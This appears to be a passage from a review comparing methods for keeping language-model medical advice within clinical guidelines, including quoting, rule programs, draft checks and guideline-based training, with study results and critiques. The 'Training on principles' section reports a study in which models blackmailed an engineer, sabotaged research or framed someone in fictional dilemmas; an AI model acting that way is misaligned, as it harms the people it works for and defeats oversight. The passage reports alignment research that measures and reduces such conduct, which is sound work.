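The chatbot found every line needed to answer the test questions, a recall of 100%. The test had 18 questions about six short guidelines, and two of the researchers chose both the questions and the reference answers. The researchers ran each question five times and pooled the lines. Average precision was only 43%, and for the guideline on hot, swollen joints it was 10%, so nine in ten of the lines printed were not in the reference answer. A program that printed the entire guideline every time would also have 100% recall. Lewis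 and colleagues noted that using only six small documents may have biased the result.

Seven doctors then tried the chatbot with a single run per question. They found a major omission in two of 55 answers. They rated 85% of the answers to the researchers' questions as very relevant, but only 44% of the answers to questions they made up themselves for a patient scenario. Finding the answers to three questions took the doctors about 90 seconds on the hospital's intranet and 34 seconds with the chatbot.

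An answer quoted word for word from a guideline can still be irrelevant. When Ive and colleagues tested line selection again in 2026, clinicians judged four of 96 answers irrelevant. In a sample exchange in the 2025 paper, the question is about the definition of a hypertensive emergency, but the answer selects the line defining hypertensive urgency, which is very high blood pressure without organ damage. This may be a numbering slip in the paper, but a doctor who saw only that line would be reading genuine hospital text about the wrong condition.

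The 2026 study also compared quoting selected lines with a retrieval baseline that used vector search and printed whole sections of the guidelines. The best version of this baseline recovered 86% of the words in the reference answers, but only 24% of the words it printed were in those answers. Line selection with a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, reached 94% and 54% on the same measures. The researchers had made the reference answers by selecting lines, which favours the line-selection method. They did not test the usual kind of retrieval, in which a model rewrites the passages.

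Quoting prevents a model from inventing a dose or softening a rule, but it also prevents the model from adapting the text to a person. The helpline could use such a system to show a volunteer its rule about suicide, but not to draft a reply to the texter who has not slept.

### Rules that a model or program follows step by step

Programmers were turning guidelines into IF-THEN rules long before language models existed. *Comprehensive Modeling and Question Answering of Cancer Clinical Practice Guidelines using LLMs* (2025) describes the use of these rule-based systems as modest, partly because they are hard to connect to other software and need regular updates. They also need structured data, such as a blood pressure in a labelled field, while much of a patient's record is prose. Language models can read prose, so researchers have returned to the idea.

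Deng, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *CPGPrompt*, had one model convert a guideline into a decision tree and another answer the yes-or-no question at each branch. For a rule such as "at least two of these three features", the second model judges each feature separately and a program counts the results. The system logs every question, answer and branch, so a clinician can find the step that went wrong. People had to check each tree, because the first model sometimes miscounted the required criteria and handled time limits imprecisely.

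The researchers tested the system with GPT-4o on 323 invented cases of headache, lower back pain or possible prostate cancer. It referred every patient who needed a referral, but so would a system that referred everybody. Its 82% precision on headaches implies that it also referred about seven in ten of the 30 headache patients who did not need a referral. It often misinterpreted phrases such as "denies neurological deficits". Every patient in the back pain set needed a referral, so precision there was certain to be perfect.

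Choosing the right referral or treatment was harder. The system's F score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.44 for headaches, 0.72 for back pain and 0.77 for prostate cancer, where many branches depend on a blood test result. The researchers generated the test cases from the trees, so the test could not reveal whether a tree misrepresented its guideline. They also did not compare the system with retrieval.

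In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) had an ordinary program make the decision instead of the model. In their system, MedDEx, the model reads the patient's record and fills in a form with fixed options. The program applies the guideline's rules to the form and selects the permitted treatments, so the same form always leads to the same decision. The model then writes the answer.

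They compared MedDEx directly with retrieval on 7,458 cases covering 440 guidelines. For each case, every method drew on the same guideline. The table shows how often each method's conclusion agreed with the guideline's.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt, no search | 83.2% | 74.3% |
| Retrieval from the guideline | 76.0% | 67.4% |
| Program applies the rules | 96.3% | 92.2% |

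Retrieval did worse than a single prompt without a search, perhaps because the search left out branches that the decision depended on. On a second test of multiple-choice questions about cancer treatment, MedDEx beat retrieval by 14 to 18 points but beat the single prompt by less than three. The rules often allowed several options, and the model still had to choose between them.

Another experiment tested rule-following separately from reading the patient record. The researchers gave a model and the program the same structured facts about lung cancer patients and asked each to choose the treatment scenario. The model agreed with the clinicians' plans in 38.3% of cases when it had only the scenario names, and in 59.5% when it also had the exact text of the guideline's entry rules. Asking it to reason step by step did not help, and adding nine worked examples lowered agreement to 35.4%. The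 program agreed with the clinicians' plans in 79.9% of cases. Perfect agreement could not be expected, because clinicians sometimes depart from guidelines.

These models have only seven or eight billion weights, and stronger ones would probably follow the rules better. They might still follow them much less reliably than a program would. In the tests by Zeng and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol was given the updated guideline but incorporated the full revision in only 77.9% of cases.

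A program can only be as accurate as the form it receives. If a decision depends on five facts and the model has an independent 95% chance of reading each one correctly, it will get all five right only 77% of the time (0.95⁵). In the lung cancer tests, MedDEx identified the exact stage of the cancer in only 18% to 32% of cases, though retrieval did so in only 1.5% to 6.2%. When the researchers replaced the form with a free-text summary and the model's guess at the stage, the program's agreement with the clinicians' plans fell from 67.0% to 24.7%.

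The main drawback is the work of translating guidelines into code. Lu and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 draft the rules, then tested the code and reviewed it by hand. Each revision of a guideline requires repeating some of this work. Much guidance is also hard to translate. *MedGuideX* (Shen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) extracted 4,750 possible recommendations from American guidelines and ended up with 2,793 working functions. It dropped some recommendations as duplicates and others because they could not be written as a condition and an action.

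A helpline could still enforce its few universal rules in code. A program might record whether anyone has asked the texter about suicide and, until someone has, block any draft that doesn't ask. This would prevent the omission even if the search returned only sleep tips. But a model would have to judge whether the question had been asked, and it might wrongly count a vague question about "dark thoughts". A rule for choosing between validation and Socratic questioning would be much harder to code.

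### Checking the draft against the source

A separate check can leave the model free to write and reject drafts that the source doesn't support. ClinicBot, the diabetes chatbot built by Nananukul and Kejriwal, uses a language model to apply three rules before it shows an answer:

- Every claim must have support in the retrieved text and cite a particular recommendation or table row.
- Every threshold must match the guideline character for character.
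- If the relevant section doesn't contain enough evidence, the chatbot declines to answer.

These rules cover invented claims and altered numbers but not the patient's own reading, so they do not catch the mistaken diagnosis of prediabetes. A program like MedDEx would have compared the reading with the threshold and taken a different branch.

The rules also don't catch omissions, because they check only the claims and numbers that an answer contains. ClinicBot's ten incomplete test answers typically lacked details such as a second choice of medicine or a less common monitoring test. Nananukul and Kejriwal did not test the chatbot without the check, so the number of errors it removed is unknown.

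The benefit of such a check depends on which errors are common. In the NOHARM tests by Wu and colleagues, omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors. If the same proportion held elsewhere, a check that caught 90% of the other errors but no omissions would remove at most 18% of severe errors (0.90 × 0.20).

To catch an omission, the check needs a list of what the answer should contain. Kim and colleagues graded answers against lists of must-have statements, but physicians had to write many of these statements question by question. A helpline could write one short list for all conversations. The list must also come from somewhere other than the search that supplied passages for the draft. If the search missed the rule about suicide, the draft about bedtimes and coffee would pass a comparison with those passages.

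### Training on principles

Developers can also train a model to follow guidelines. In December 2024, OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to recall written rules and reason over them before it answers. Anthropic has since tested which kind of training carries over to new situations.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied fictional dilemmas in which a model can pursue its goal through serious misconduct, such as blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of tests. Training it on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well lowered the rate only to 15%. When the replies in the training data also discussed the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and training on nearly three times as much of this material lowered it to about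 1%.

The researchers also trained a model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical problem and the model gives advice. The model has no tools and no dilemma of its own in these conversations, but training on 3 million tokens of them worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of cases resembling the test. Training on advice also generalized better. Training on the test-like cases did not reduce misconduct on separate automated audits. On an older version of the audit, the model trained on advice had the best overall misconduct score of the models compared.

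To make this training data, Claude rewrote the reply in each conversation with the relevant section of its constitution in the prompt. The constitution is Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. The developers in effect supplied the relevant passage while Claude wrote the examples so that later models would not need it when answering. Without this rewriting, the trained model's misconduct rate was 19%.

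In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution, combined with stories of AI systems behaving well, also reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The documents did not demonstrate how to respond to the test scenarios.

Professional codes also contain principles that apply to unforeseen cases. A model that had learned why a peer supporter should not prescribe might decline to recommend a herbal remedy as well as a sleeping tablet. But Kutasov and colleagues tested serious misconduct in fictional settings, not professional conduct, and they did not compare training with putting the constitution in the prompt. Principles also cannot replace the local handbook where services have different rules.

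### Training on a guideline's decision path

A clinical guideline provides more specific training material because it sets out which facts lead to which action. Shen, Cao and colleagues ran their 2,793 functions on invented patients to produce questions with known answers. For some questions, they changed one fact about the patient and asked how the recommendation would change. They trained two Qwen3.5 models on this material and called the results MedGuideX.

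A model can follow a guideline's steps and still give the wrong answer, or reach the right answer by an unsound route. Bhatt and Zitnik (2026), in *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning*, designed a training method called GUIDER to improve both. During training, the model writes out its decision path and an answer, and receives the reward

R = A × (1 + λP)

A is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. P measures how closely the written path matches several plausible paths through the guideline, and λ sets how much P counts. A wrong answer scores zero, however well its reasoning follows the guideline. Bhatt and Zitnik used several paths because two doctors can reach the same decision by different valid paths, and a single reference path would penalise one of them.

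The table shows Qwen3-14B's results on cancer treatment questions. Accuracy is the benchmark's weighted score for answers, and adherence is its score for following the guideline.

| Training | Accuracy | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 52.3 | 47.2 |
| Imitating correct answers | 78.0 | 53.1 |
| Imitating answers and one decision path | 64.0 | 71.3 |
| GUIDER | 82.5 | 73.5 |

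Imitating a single path made the model follow the guideline more closely but lowered its accuracy by 14 points. GUIDER avoided that loss. It also beat GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 70.0 for accuracy and 67.2 for adherence without this training. That comparison favors GUIDER, because its training questions came from the same benchmark as the test. On another set of clinical questions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 2.8 out of 5 and GUIDER scored 1.9.

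The reward measures the match between paths by counting shared words, so it can fail to match two differently worded descriptions of the same clinical step. The trained model also does not look up a guideline when it answers, so the path it writes comes from its weights and may reflect an old edition. A clinician can still compare that path with the guideline. Bhatt and Zitnik did not compare GUIDER with retrieval.

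### Direct comparisons with retrieval

Shen, Cao and colleagues did compare their training with retrieval. Across four tests, their training raised the nine-billion-weight model's average accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, while retrieving guideline passages raised it by 0.8. Training on the raw guideline text lowered accuracy by 4.8 points, so the model needed the worked cases and not just the documents. On the test with the largest gain, training corrected 133 answers but also made 55 previously correct answers wrong.

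In the same comparison, an adaptation of CPGPrompt's decision trees reduced accuracy by 13.1 points. The tasks were very different from those on which MedDEx succeeded, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Each of the MedDEx cases in the direct comparison came with a guideline that covered the decision, whereas Shen, Cao and colleagues mostly tested diagnosis and exam questions, for which there may be no suitable tree. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how well retrieval keeps advice to a governing document. MedDEx also used a program to choose the branches from a completed form, while CPGPrompt relies on a model's answer at every step.

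The table compares the methods. The entries on forms of off-guideline advice are partly inferred from how each method works, because few of the studies counted contradictions, omissions and overstepping separately.

| Method | What is enforced | How a rule is updated | Can a reader inspect the source? | Off-guideline advice it should reduce | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | Nothing, though the passage influences the answer | Edit the document | Yes | Contradiction, and omission if the search finds the rule | Many tests of accuracy, few of conduct |
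| Quoting only | The document's exact wording | Edit the document | Yes | Contradiction caused by invented or altered text | Limited: clinicians rated answers from one hospital's guidelines only, with automatic scores for other guidelines; no comparison found with retrieval that rewrites |
| Model walks through a decision tree | The order of the questions and the branches | Revise and recheck the tree | Yes, with a log of each step | Omission of steps in the tree | Weak: invented cases, and worse than retrieval in one adaptation |
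| Program applies the rules | The decision that follows from the recorded facts | Revise and test the code | Yes, with the path taken | Contradiction and omission, where rules can be coded | Moderate: clearly better than retrieval, but only with small models |
| Check before display | Citations and exact thresholds | Edit the document | Yes | Contradiction and unsupported claims | Weak: 30 questions, with no test of the check itself |
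| Training on principles | Nothing at the time of use | Retrain the model | The principles, but not a passage behind each answer | Perhaps overstepping | Good for serious misconduct in fictional tests; no comparison with retrieval found |
| Training on decision paths | Nothing at the time of use | Retrain the model | Only by comparing the answer with the guideline | Contradiction and skipped steps | Moderate: MedGuideX beat retrieval, mostly on diagnosis and exam questions |

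Developers can train a model on guidelines and also put relevant passages in its prompt. Shen, Cao and colleagues tested this combination on 300 cases based on guidelines they had kept out of training. With the relevant passages in the prompt, the original nine-billion-weight model chose the right action in 58.7% of cases and MedGuideX in 68.3%. Training on other guidelines had made the model better at applying one it had not trained on. The gain was largest when a changed fact called for a different recommendation. The original model got both versions of the case right in 35 of 100 pairs, and MedGuideX in 51.
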